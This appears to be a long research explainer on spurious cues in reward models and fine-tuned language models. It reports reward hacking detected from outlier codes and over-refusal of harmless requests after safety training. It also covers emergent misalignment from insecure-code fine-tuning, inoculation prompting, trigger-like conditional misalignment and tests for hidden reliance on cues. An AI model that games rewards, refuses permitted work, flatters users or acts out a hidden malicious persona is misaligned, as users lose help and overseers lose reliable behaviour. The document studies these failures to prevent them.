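| Language model | InfoRM alone | InfoRM with outlier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9 won, 28.4 lost | 42.8 won, 16.1 lost |
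| Mistral-7B | 37.6 won, 32.9 lost | 45.2 won, 20.2 lost |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 won, 37.8 lost | 33.9 won, 27.1 lost |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1 won, 27.3 lost | 42.1 won, 18.8 lost |

Miao and colleagues found that some reward hacking remained on these prompts, so compression alone had not removed every feature that the language model could exploit. They used the outlier penalty in the last column to address this.

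### Detecting reward hacking from outliers

The penalty relies on a pattern in the compressed codes. Answers that exploited the reward model tended to lie far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. The 2024 version grouped the new answers into clusters and measured how far each cluster was from the nearest old answer. The 2025 version measures the distance of each answer:

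$$D=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here *s* is the code of the new answer, *μ* is the average code of the old answers and *Σ* describes how they vary. The measure gives more weight to differences in directions where the old answers varied little. Straight-line distance did not clearly separate the hacked answers.

If the old codes roughly follow a bell curve, statistical theory gives the probability of a distance this large. The method flags an answer when that probability is below 1%, and it uses the share of flagged answers as a measure of reward hacking. In training with a standard reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Developers can use such a rise as a signal to stop training. They can also reduce the reward by a multiple of the distance, which is the outlier penalty in the table.

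Hacked answers stood out much less reliably in the internal states of a standard reward model, where ordinary answers were often outliers too. So compression did produce a more useful representation. But GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, using a list of known symptoms such as excessive caution and repetition, so the evidence covers only familiar kinds of hacking. An answer can also be an outlier because it uses a new trick or because it is better in a new way, and the distance penalty discourages both.

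### A bottleneck that keeps length

Nothing in the bottleneck formula refers to quality. Suppose that the longer answer is the preferred one in 75% of comparisons, and that recording which answer is longer takes one bit. A description of the answers' quality predicts the choice 80% of the time but takes ten bits, because it has to cover accuracy, relevance and so on. Suppose also that the two cues make their mistakes independently. Each code then has the following value:

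| What the code keeps | Bits about the choice | Other bits | Value at *β* = 0.001 | Value at *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.28 | 9.72 | 0.27 | −0.69 |
| Both | 0.40 | 10.53 | 0.39 | −0.65 |

A loose bottleneck keeps both length and quality, since length adds information for little penalty, but a tight one keeps only length. No value of *β* makes keeping quality alone the best of the three options.

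A capable encoder could avoid this problem by assessing quality before the bottleneck and passing on only the result, which also takes one bit. A tight bottleneck would then favour quality, because quality predicts 80% of the choices and length predicts 75%. InfoRM's encoder is a large language model, so it may be able to do this. But if length had predicted 85% of the choices, a tight bottleneck would have favoured length even with such an encoder.

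More fundamentally, the formula depends only on which features go with which choices in the training data. Two groups of annotators might pick the longer answer equally often, one because they want the detail and the other because they are skimming. If their comparisons were identical, every code would have the same value for both groups, although only the first wants a reward for detail. More comparisons of the same kind would not help; the solution requires either information from outside the data about which features matter or data with cases that separate those features.

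### Naming the feature to ignore

Li and colleagues' method, DIR, requires naming the unwanted feature, such as answer length. It trains a small network to predict from the reward model's internal state which of two answers is longer, and trains the reward model to make this hard. DIR penalises only information about the named feature, whereas InfoRM penalises all information that doesn't help predict which answer is preferred.

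They compared InfoRM and DIR on flattery. In one version of the training data, they added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 40% of the pairs, and made that answer the preferred one in 70% of those pairs. They then tested the models on pairs where the worse answer began with the phrase. The standard reward model was right 82.6% of the time, InfoRM 87.2% and DIR 88.6%. DIR also beat InfoRM in seven of the eight other versions of this test.

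InfoRM's improvement shows that a bottleneck doesn't always keep a simple cue. But the phrase was a weak cue, since a model that followed it where it appeared and guessed elsewhere would be right on only 58% of the training pairs. This made the case easier than the example with length.

When length was the feature to discard, the language model trained with DIR averaged 66.2% across nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for InfoRM. Without one trivia test, the gap shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.7. DIR reduced the correlation between length and reward only from 0.533 to 0.468. It did better with formatting, cutting the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 51.2% and for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%.

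### Training on pairs that differ in one respect

Adding comparisons in which only one thing changes can also supply the missing knowledge. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing comparisons, rewrote the rejected answer to add padding, jargon or another unwanted feature, and kept the original winner. Further training on these pairs cut average disagreement between reward models and people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

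The rises may come from the design of the pairs. The unwanted feature always appears in the losing answer, so the model can learn to penalise it instead of ignoring it. This helps when the model favoured the feature too much, as with jargon. But before the extra training, the models favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so any added penalty moved them away from human judgement.

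*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces Crome, a method that uses pairs of answers labelled as ties to teach reward models to ignore irrelevant features. Crome asks a language model what makes a good answer to a given question. It then has answers rewritten to be better or worse in one of those respects, such as accuracy, and trains the reward model to prefer the better version. To create a tie, it pairs two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the reward model should give both the same score, even if they differ in length or style.

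Training on a tie penalises a reward model that favours longer answers. If the model gives the longer answer a 75% chance of winning, its loss on the tie is 0.84, compared with 0.69 if it gives each answer 50%. The same penalty applies when the model favours an answer for any other difference in style, so nobody has to know in advance that length is the problem.

Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on its safety questions by up to 13.2%. It also did better at picking the best of many candidate answers, and the advantage held as the number of candidates grew. Larger pools are harder because they are more likely to contain an answer that exploits a rare flaw in the reward model.

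The method still depends on the language model to identify what makes an answer good. If it treats confident phrasing as part of quality, the reward model will learn from the rewritten pairs to favour that phrasing. The tied pairs train the reward model to ignore style, but both answers in them are irrelevant to the question, so the reward model still has to generalise to relevant answers.

Agreement with the user is an especially hard feature to discard because agreeing is sometimes right. Fein and colleagues reduced some of the simpler biases by removing a direction from the reward models' internal activity, but doing this for agreement also made the models less likely to favor responses that agreed with users who were correct.

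### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that correcting one bias can strengthen another. They trained a small Llama model against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in the answer. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on trivia questions and did not change on multiple-choice questions.

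Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. Confidence probably rose because hedges add words and reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, so cutting them improves the score in two ways. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence reduced accuracy, since a model trained to be brief may also leave out useful reasoning. In Khani and Liang's linear models, deleting one spurious cue likewise increased the weight on another.

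The usual tests of reward models can miss this because they score a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can get identical results on such a set whether it removes a bias, moves it to another feature or makes the answers worse, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model and the test set the same and changes only the language model that trains on the reward. Different language models start out producing different answers, so the same reward can push them in different directions.

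One correction for length cut the average correlation between length and reward across a whole test set from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Reinforcement learning depends on the comparison within a prompt, because the language model can change its answer but not the prompt.

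Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train a language model, or to select its answers, and then measuring the quality, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. A study that did would still cover only the features it measured.

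## Fine-tuning language models with a cue or concept removed

Besides using a reward model, developers can try to control which cues or concepts a language model itself learns to use. They usually do this during fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model to produce the right behaviour in response to the wrong cue, and it can also teach the model far more than the examples show.

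### Refusing because of a word

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Many of those requests contain words such as "exploit" or "vulnerability", but so do harmless ones, such as a request for help repairing a website. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters ordinary safety training by reinforcement learning. The share of harmful requests it handled safely rose from 46% to nearly 100%. But it also refused 74% of harmless requests that merely sounded sensitive, up from less than 2%.

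The model seems to have learned two shortcuts in turn. Its refusals came to depend on the formatting markers around a request during the first 40 training steps, and then on sensitive words over the next 60. By then it was receiving almost the full reward, so the remaining corrections, as with the bird classifiers, were too small to teach it much about what mattered, which here was the user's intent.

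Liu and colleagues masked each word of a harmful request in turn and measured how much the probability of refusal changed, to find which words influenced it most. They then had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing those words, and added these requests to the training with a reward for helpful answers. They also trained the model to give the same safe response when it could not attend to the formatting markers, so that its safe responses would depend less on formatting.

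False refusals fell from 74% to 31%, while safe handling of harmful requests fell from 99.9% to 97.1%. The model still refused 47% of requests in the worst of the three harmless sets. The new requests accounted for nearly all of the drop in false refusals, since the rate was still 70% without them.

Randomly chosen words achieved much of the reduction in false refusals that the most influential words did. In a version where the model imitated sample answers, false refusals fell from 49% to 35% with random words and to 28% with influential ones. However, random words reduced safe handling of harmful requests more, from 90% to 80%, compared with 86% for influential words.

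### Alice and Bob

A cue can also determine whether a model uses an ability it has. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model to fail this way, so their experiment shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

In one experiment, each multiple-choice question began with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The training data contained equal numbers of answers from two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning on this data, a small model, Gemma 3 1B, answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whichever label it saw.

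The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A but fell from 0.40 to 0 on label B, although the questions were identical. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

If *w* is the probability that the model answers as Alice, and either character is right with probability *r* when it does answer, then

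$$\text{accuracy on A}=w\,r,\qquad \text{accuracy on B}=(1-w)\,r$$

Training on label A pushes *w* towards 1, which gives the best possible score on A and the worst on B. Label B never appears, so no training example pushes *w* back down. The formula predicts that accuracy on A doubles as *w* goes from a half to 1. Accuracy rose by less than that because Barzdukas and colleagues always took the model's most likely answer. In preliminary runs that sampled answers instead, it doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

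The original Gemma model scored 0.65 on these questions, so the reinforcement learning mostly recovered an ability the model already had. Larger models behaved the same way, as did a model trained on two kinds of question without artificial labels. In another version, the labels were years. Training on 2025 tasks left the model underperforming on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027. A developer who retrained such a model every year would still find it underperforming on each new year's tasks until the next retraining.

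### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite problem, where a model generalizes a narrow lesson too broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this broad misbehaviour after narrow training emergent misalignment. How often it appears depends heavily on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

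The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code to teach a security course, so the model seems to learn something about the character who would write such code unasked. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that this kind of fine-tuning strengthens internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they artificially strengthened a single feature in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Adjusting single features in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal.

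Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, argue that this malicious character is a shortcut. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on the insecure code using either low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change, or full fine-tuning. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after low-rank fine-tuning and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They argue that a restricted method has too little room to build a separate skill for writing flawed code, so it strengthens a character the model already represents. Consistent with this, loosening the restriction in steps lowered the rate from 10.4% to 1.3%.

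However, full fine-tuning does not prevent misalignment in every case. After full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice, about 22% of the model's answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that learning to give such advice is already similar to learning to misbehave broadly, so the model needs no shortcut to become broadly misaligned.

### Projecting a concept out

If fine-tuning works by strengthening an existing concept, a developer could make that concept unavailable while the model trains. Casademunt and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. It has three steps:

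1. Find a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for the unwanted concept.
2. During fine-tuning, remove the part of the activity that lies along that direction every time the model processes text.
3. After fine-tuning, stop removing it and use the model normally.

At each point in the text, a layer's activity is a list of numbers *h*. If *d* is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1, the second step replaces *h* with

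$$h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

For example, if *d* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (5, 0), then *h*·*d* is 3 and *h*′ is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along *d*. Elazar and colleagues erased properties from BERT in much the same way, but after training, to see which encoded properties the model used. Here the removal happens during fine-tuning, so it changes what the model learns. Making the concept stronger cannot improve the model's answers in training, because the next layer never receives it.

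Casademunt and colleagues looked for directions with two standard interpretability tools, one that finds the main ways activity varies and one that splits it into many separate features. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

Drake and Eberstadt's own test used a simpler direction, the difference between the model's average activity on misaligned and on aligned answers. Removing it during low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

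The timing of the removal also matters. Nadaf removed a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B's activations during fine-tuning on bad advice, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of its misaligned answers. Blocking weight changes along those directions, without altering the activations, made no difference.

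The same idea can help with spurious cues. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, while blocking internal features that represented artefacts of the records. This improved the model's predictions, whereas blocking an equal number of features related to mortality made the predictions worse. The benefit therefore depended on which features were blocked.

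### Pushing instead of removing

A small change to the procedure can reverse its effect. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and, at each step, subtracted a fixed amount along the misalignment direction. The share of misaligned answers, averaged over three runs, rose from 24% to 50%. Subtracting along random directions never raised it.

The likely reason is that the model learned to compensate for the subtraction. Suppose the training answers are easiest to produce when activity along the direction is 2. If the developer subtracts 4 throughout training, the weights must produce 6 to compensate, and the activity stays at 6 once the subtraction stops. Projection avoids this because it removes whatever activity the weights produce along the direction.

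By the same arithmetic, if a developer added 2 during training, the weights would not need to change. Chen and colleagues use this approach, which they call preventative steering. They push the model towards a trait during training so that it doesn't learn the trait. Inoculation prompting, described below, does something similar with words.

Drake and Eberstadt's result shows that a developer can find the right direction and still make the problem worse. They did not test projection on the medical advice, so their result doesn't show that concept ablation fails there.

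### When the model needs the concept

The model was supposed to learn to give bad advice in one field without becoming malicious elsewhere, but Nadaf's intervention reduced its success at giving that advice from 0.902 to zero. This may be because giving reckless advice is part of the reckless character that Nadaf removed.

Nadaf points out that the collapse partly results from how it was measured. The same alignment score measured both the narrow task and the broad misbehaviour, so anything that improved all the answers would count as failing to learn the task. Losing the ability to give bad advice would also be welcome in practice. But a similar collapse could be a problem when the narrow skill is useful, such as for writing a convincing villain or recognising a scam.

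A gentler method discourages a concept from growing but leaves its ordinary use alone. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{task loss}+\lambda\sum_{k}\max(0,\;z_k-z_k^{\text{base}})^2$$

Here *z*ₖ is the activity of an unwanted feature *k* in the model being trained, and the "base" value is its activity in the original model on the same text. The penalty is zero until training pushes a feature above its original level, and *λ* sets how heavily it counts. (For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to decreases instead.)

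Across six kinds of bad training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average, and performance on the narrow task fell by only 4%. So, at least in these cases, a model can learn the narrow bad behavior without most of the broad misalignment. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. The evidence suggests that other features in the same part of the network had begun to produce it. Adding those features to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

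### Who chooses the concept?

All these methods depend on someone deciding in advance what the model should not learn. Drake and Eberstadt needed misaligned answers to compute their direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had to train a model that misbehaved before they could search for features that both cause and repair the misbehaviour. Nadaf found the directions before any fine-tuning, by comparing the model's activity when a prompt described the speaker as reckless with its activity when the prompt described the speaker as careful. But Nadaf still had to think of recklessness as the trait to look for.

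Developers don't have to repeat this work for every dataset. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found their 20 features using bad financial advice, and the same features reduced misalignment from bad health, legal and career advice. This helps with new sources of a known problem, but not with a trait nobody has thought of. Reward-model methods that require developers to name the feature to discard have the same limitation.

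A wrong choice can be harmful, as the mortality features showed. Inspecting the model's internal activity cannot settle whether a concept is an artefact or a real clue, because that depends on the task and sometimes on who is using the model. For example, a hospital's name is a spurious cue for pneumonia, but it could be a legitimate one for predicting waiting times.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also name the unwanted trait in the training prompts, without intervening directly on the model's internals. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. To teach it the capitals but not the Spanish, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, then left it out when they tested the model. The model answered in English, often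 in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned the Spanish and almost never used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so training has less to correct. If the model would choose Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 98% with it, training with the instruction only has to raise the rate by 2 points, rather than 99, to reach 100%. The instruction acts like the easy backgrounds in the bird pictures, except that the developer adds it on purpose, to stop the model from learning something unwanted, and then removes it.

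Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that models learned from three different datasets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. One dataset contained only unpopular tastes in art and music, with nothing malicious. An instruction of similar length and wording that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect. Around the same time, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic developed the same technique to stop models from learning to cheat on software tests.

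Later studies have replicated the main result. In Drake and Eberstadt's setting, projection lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while a prompt presenting the flawed code as a legitimate security exercise lowered it to zero. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that misalignment fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, however, found that their feature penalty balanced safety and the narrow task better, so the ranking of the methods seems to depend on the setting.

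Inoculation is easy to adopt because it doesn't require access to the model's internal activity. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Hidden behind the prompt

An inoculated model has still been trained on bad examples, and the bad behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the format of the training examples. They then inoculated it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most runs, the inoculated model almost never called itself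 Hitler when tested without an instruction. But the behaviour returned when the prompt said "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of the training instruction.

The model had apparently tied the behaviour to the form of the instruction as well as its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise found that a negated instruction often still produced misaligned behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that misbehaviour returned most with prompts that produced internal activity in the model closest to that produced by the training prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than comparing the prompts' texts did.

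Mixing bad examples with good ones has a similar side effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Mentions of fish worked like the label "Distribution: B", although nobody had written two characters into the data.

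These experiments mostly trained models on answers written by another model or a person. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, which seems to reduce the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lies it had written itself, harmless variants of the instruction no longer caused misalignment. The exact instruction still caused it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's lies. The benefit was less consistent in other models.

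Wanted behaviour can also become tied to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can make what a model learns depend on that prompt. Part of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from testing the model without a prompt it always saw in training. Rewording the instruction across examples restored more of the wanted trait, but also more of the unwanted one. Dependence on a fixed prompt can't be the whole explanation, because instructions that describe the unwanted trait work better than placebo instructions.

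### Adding a few clean examples

If every training example carries the instruction, the model gets no examples of how to behave without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore set aside the 5% of examples that showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They paired these with varied ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and inoculated the rest. Across six pairs of traits, models showed less of the unwanted trait and kept more of the wanted one than with plain inoculation.

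Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation instruction attached helped less, so the prompts mattered as well as the repetition. Mistakenly treating a bad example as clean noticeably increased the unwanted trait, while inoculating a clean one did little harm, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

Africa and Holmes went further by replacing the English instruction with a newly invented token. They taught the model what the token meant, used it as the inoculation prompt, and deleted it before deployment. Their analysis suggests that this hides the trait behind an input users cannot type and doesn't delete it. The table shows how much of each unwanted trait remained in the model Qwen3.6-27B when no prompt asked for it. The figures are percentages or scores out of 100, and both inoculation methods include clean examples:

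| Unwanted trait | No inoculation | English instruction | Invented token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a performance measure | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| Writing code that only passes the given tests | 96.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 29.8 | 17.7 | 27.4 |
| Harassment | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the test-specific code but reduced harassment much less, and the invented token barely reduced agreement with wrong answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* suggests that this agreement is hard to remove because a model that stops agreeing with a false claim must also work out the right answer and give it. Inoculated models rarely did so on a test about greatest common divisors.

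## How to test whether a system ignores the right things

An inoculated model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training instruction, so you can't tell from a good test score which cues a system uses. *Position* (2026) formally states that a score fails to identify a property, such as which cue a policy relies on, if two policies have the same score but differ in that property. A behavioural test adds a measurement on which those two policies differ.

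Suppose a housing association has an assistant that reads tenants' repair messages and marks each one as urgent or routine. In the records it learned from, tenants who noticed a dripping tap at night usually waited until morning to report it:

| Out of 1,000 messages | Sent by day | Sent at night |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 400 | 100 |
| Routine | 499 | 1 |

An assistant that judges every message by the fault it describes could score 100% on these records, while one that marks every night message as urgent and considers the fault only in daytime messages could score 99.9%. The association doesn't know which kind it has. It is about to launch an app, and tenants will start reporting dripping taps at midnight, which the second kind of assistant would mark as urgent.

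### State which situations the system must handle

Whether it is right to ignore a cue depends on where the system will be used, so testing starts with a written statement of what may change and what will stay the same. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give a precise version. They consider every situation that has the form

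$$P_{\text{train}}(Y)\;P(S\mid Y)\;P_{\text{train}}(X_Y\mid Y)\;P_{\text{train}}(X\mid X_Y,S)$$

where *Y* is the right answer, *S* is the spurious cue, *X* is the text and *X*<sub>Y</sub> is the part of the text that bears on the answer. Only *P*(*S* | *Y*), the link between cue and answer, can change. For the assistant, this means that any mix of faults may arrive at night, but the share of urgent messages and the way tenants describe faults stay as they were.

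Writing this down can expose a problem before anyone runs a test. If the app is easier to use than the phone, tenants will probably report more minor faults, and the share of urgent messages will fall. The statement should also say when the cue legitimately matters. A broken boiler may be more urgent on a January night than on a January morning, so the assistant shouldn't always ignore the hour. Writing the statement takes knowledge of tenants and repairs, and if it is wrong, the assistant can pass every later test and still fail in use.

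### Change one cue and hold the rest fixed

The most direct way to test whether the assistant uses the hour is to give it the same message twice, once with a daytime timestamp and once with a nighttime one, and compare the responses. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals or knowledge of the correct answers.

Suppose the association does this with 100 messages. In 30 pairs only the night version comes back as urgent, and in two pairs only the daytime version does. The net effect of the hour is 28 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance:

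$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(30-2)^2}{30+2}=24.5$$

Here *b* and *c* count the changes in each direction. If the hour had no net effect, the result would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran this test on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence in the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Religion appeared in its written reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed the effect.

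In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) swapped a single gender word in prompts about hospital discharge summaries, covering 16 diseases for which gender has no bearing on the diagnosis. The model's answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. These figures count changes in both directions, so they are not comparable with the 3.7 points.

A net effect can hide changes that cancel out. If 16 of the association's pairs had changed in each direction, the net effect would have been zero, even though the hour affected 32 answers. Counting all changes instead can overstate the effect, because a model that samples its answers at random will sometimes change them even when the message stays the same. Sending some messages twice without edits gives a baseline. The edit may also create an odd message, such as one that begins "Good evening" and carries a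 timestamp of 2 p.m. And a changed answer isn't always a mistake, as the boiler shows.

### Find more cues to change

Recent tools use language models to suggest cues that the developers haven't listed. Arcuschin and colleagues show a language model 30 examples of a task and ask what might sway a decision. The model then writes versions of each case with the suggested cue added or removed, and a second check discards cues whose edits also change something else. Across seven models, the tool found preferences that researchers had already found by hand, such as for gender and race, and new ones, such as for fluency in Spanish. It reports only cues that a model's reasoning rarely mentions, so a team that wants to know every cue a model uses would also need to keep the others.

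In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write each suspected cue as a short piece of code, such as a check for whether a sentence contains "never". They run the code on the training examples and keep a cue only if it correlates with the same label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits examples to remove the cue without changing the right answer, and they measure whether the classifier's prediction changes.

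They tried this on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten cues passed the statistical checks. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model, used six. One cue multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, yet neither model relied on it. A strong pattern in the data is therefore a reason to test whether a model uses a cue, but it doesn't show that the model does.

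On film reviews, the tool could test 13 cues, mostly words that express sentiment, and found that the classifier used none of them. The classifier may still have used such words, because an edit that removes one word of praise but keeps the review positive has to leave other praise in place, and the classifier can use that instead.

The edits are fairly good, but six of the 100 checked had changed the right answer. When a text contained several cues, the editor removed them together, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one cue.

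For the housing association, a tool of this kind might suggest capital letters, the word "emergency" and the name of the building, and staff could test each one by editing messages.

### Build conflict cases

Changing the hour reveals whether the assistant uses it but not how often it goes wrong as a result. For that, the association needs conflict cases with answers that someone has checked. In the old records, only one message in 1,000 reports a minor fault at night. If a share *p* of messages are conflict cases, the probability that *n* random messages include none is

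$$(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 0.001, 1,000 random tests will include no conflict cases 37% of the time, and 3,000 tests will include none 5% of the time. The chance that 3,000 tests reveal no failure rises to 22% if the assistant handles half of the conflict cases correctly. Collecting 100 conflict cases, enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, would take about 100,000 random messages.

Staff could instead spend a day or two writing 100 midnight messages about minor faults. If the assistant gets all 100 right, its failure rate on messages like these is probably below 3%, because a system that failed 3% of the time would pass all 100 only about 5% of the time. In a simulated task, searching for high-regret situations can find conflict cases automatically, but it requires a reliable score for every situation.

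Conflict cases can expose very strong reliance on a cue. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct. Each prompt ended with a user's opinion of the solution. In the training data, one opinion accompanied 95% of the solutions in one class and 5% in the other, and the test set reversed those figures. On average, the models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one in 6.2% of test comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

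A test set made up only of tap faults reported at midnight could mislead the association, because an assistant that marked every night message as routine would get them all right and still miss a burst pipe at 3 a.m. The set should include urgent and routine faults reported both by day and at night, and the association should track accuracy on the worst of these four combinations, as with Waterbirds. The failure rate on constructed cases doesn't measure how often the assistant will fail in use, which also depends on how common such messages become.

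### Compare performance across environments

Real records from other places may contain conflicts that nobody thought to include in the built cases. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of messages in the towns it learned from, but on only 88% in a town that has had an app for a year. Something about the new town is causing more errors. It could be the hour of the messages, older buildings, or staff who define "urgent" differently. The association can check whether the errors cluster at night, then change the hour in some of that town's messages to see whether the assistant's answers change.

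This comparison requires correct answers from several places. An unchanged score is only weak evidence of safety, because the hour may be equally reliable in both towns, or midnight taps may be too rare to affect the average.

Robustness to one shift may also fail to carry over to another. Ravuru and Srivastava tested their models on sentence pairs designed so that shared words would mislead them. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on these pairs and BERT scored 52.4%. But when they trained both models to detect toxic comments, RoBERTa scored 55.7% on the group of comments where it did worst, and BERT scored 59.0% on its worst group.

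### Check whether an ignored cue is still encoded

Suppose the association deletes the timestamp from the assistant's input. Changing the hour now has no effect, but the assistant may still infer it from phrases such as "good evening" or "I can't sleep". To check, researchers can train a decoder to predict the hour from the assistant's internal states. If the decoder succeeds, those states still contain the information, and later training could teach the assistant to rely on it again.

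The decoder requires access to the network's internal states and a set of messages whose hour is known. Even if the decoder can recover the hour, the hour may not affect any answer. The network may also encode the hour in a form too complicated for that decoder, so a failure doesn't prove that the hour is absent.

A quiz that a model fails cannot show whether information was removed from the model or only hidden, and the difference matters for safety. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods meant to make a model "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

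### Intervene to see whether the cue is used

Researchers can test whether the assistant uses a cue it encodes by erasing that cue from its internal activity, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. For example, they could take a message about a dripping tap sent at midnight, erase the direction that represents night, and check whether the assistant's answer changes from "urgent" to "routine".

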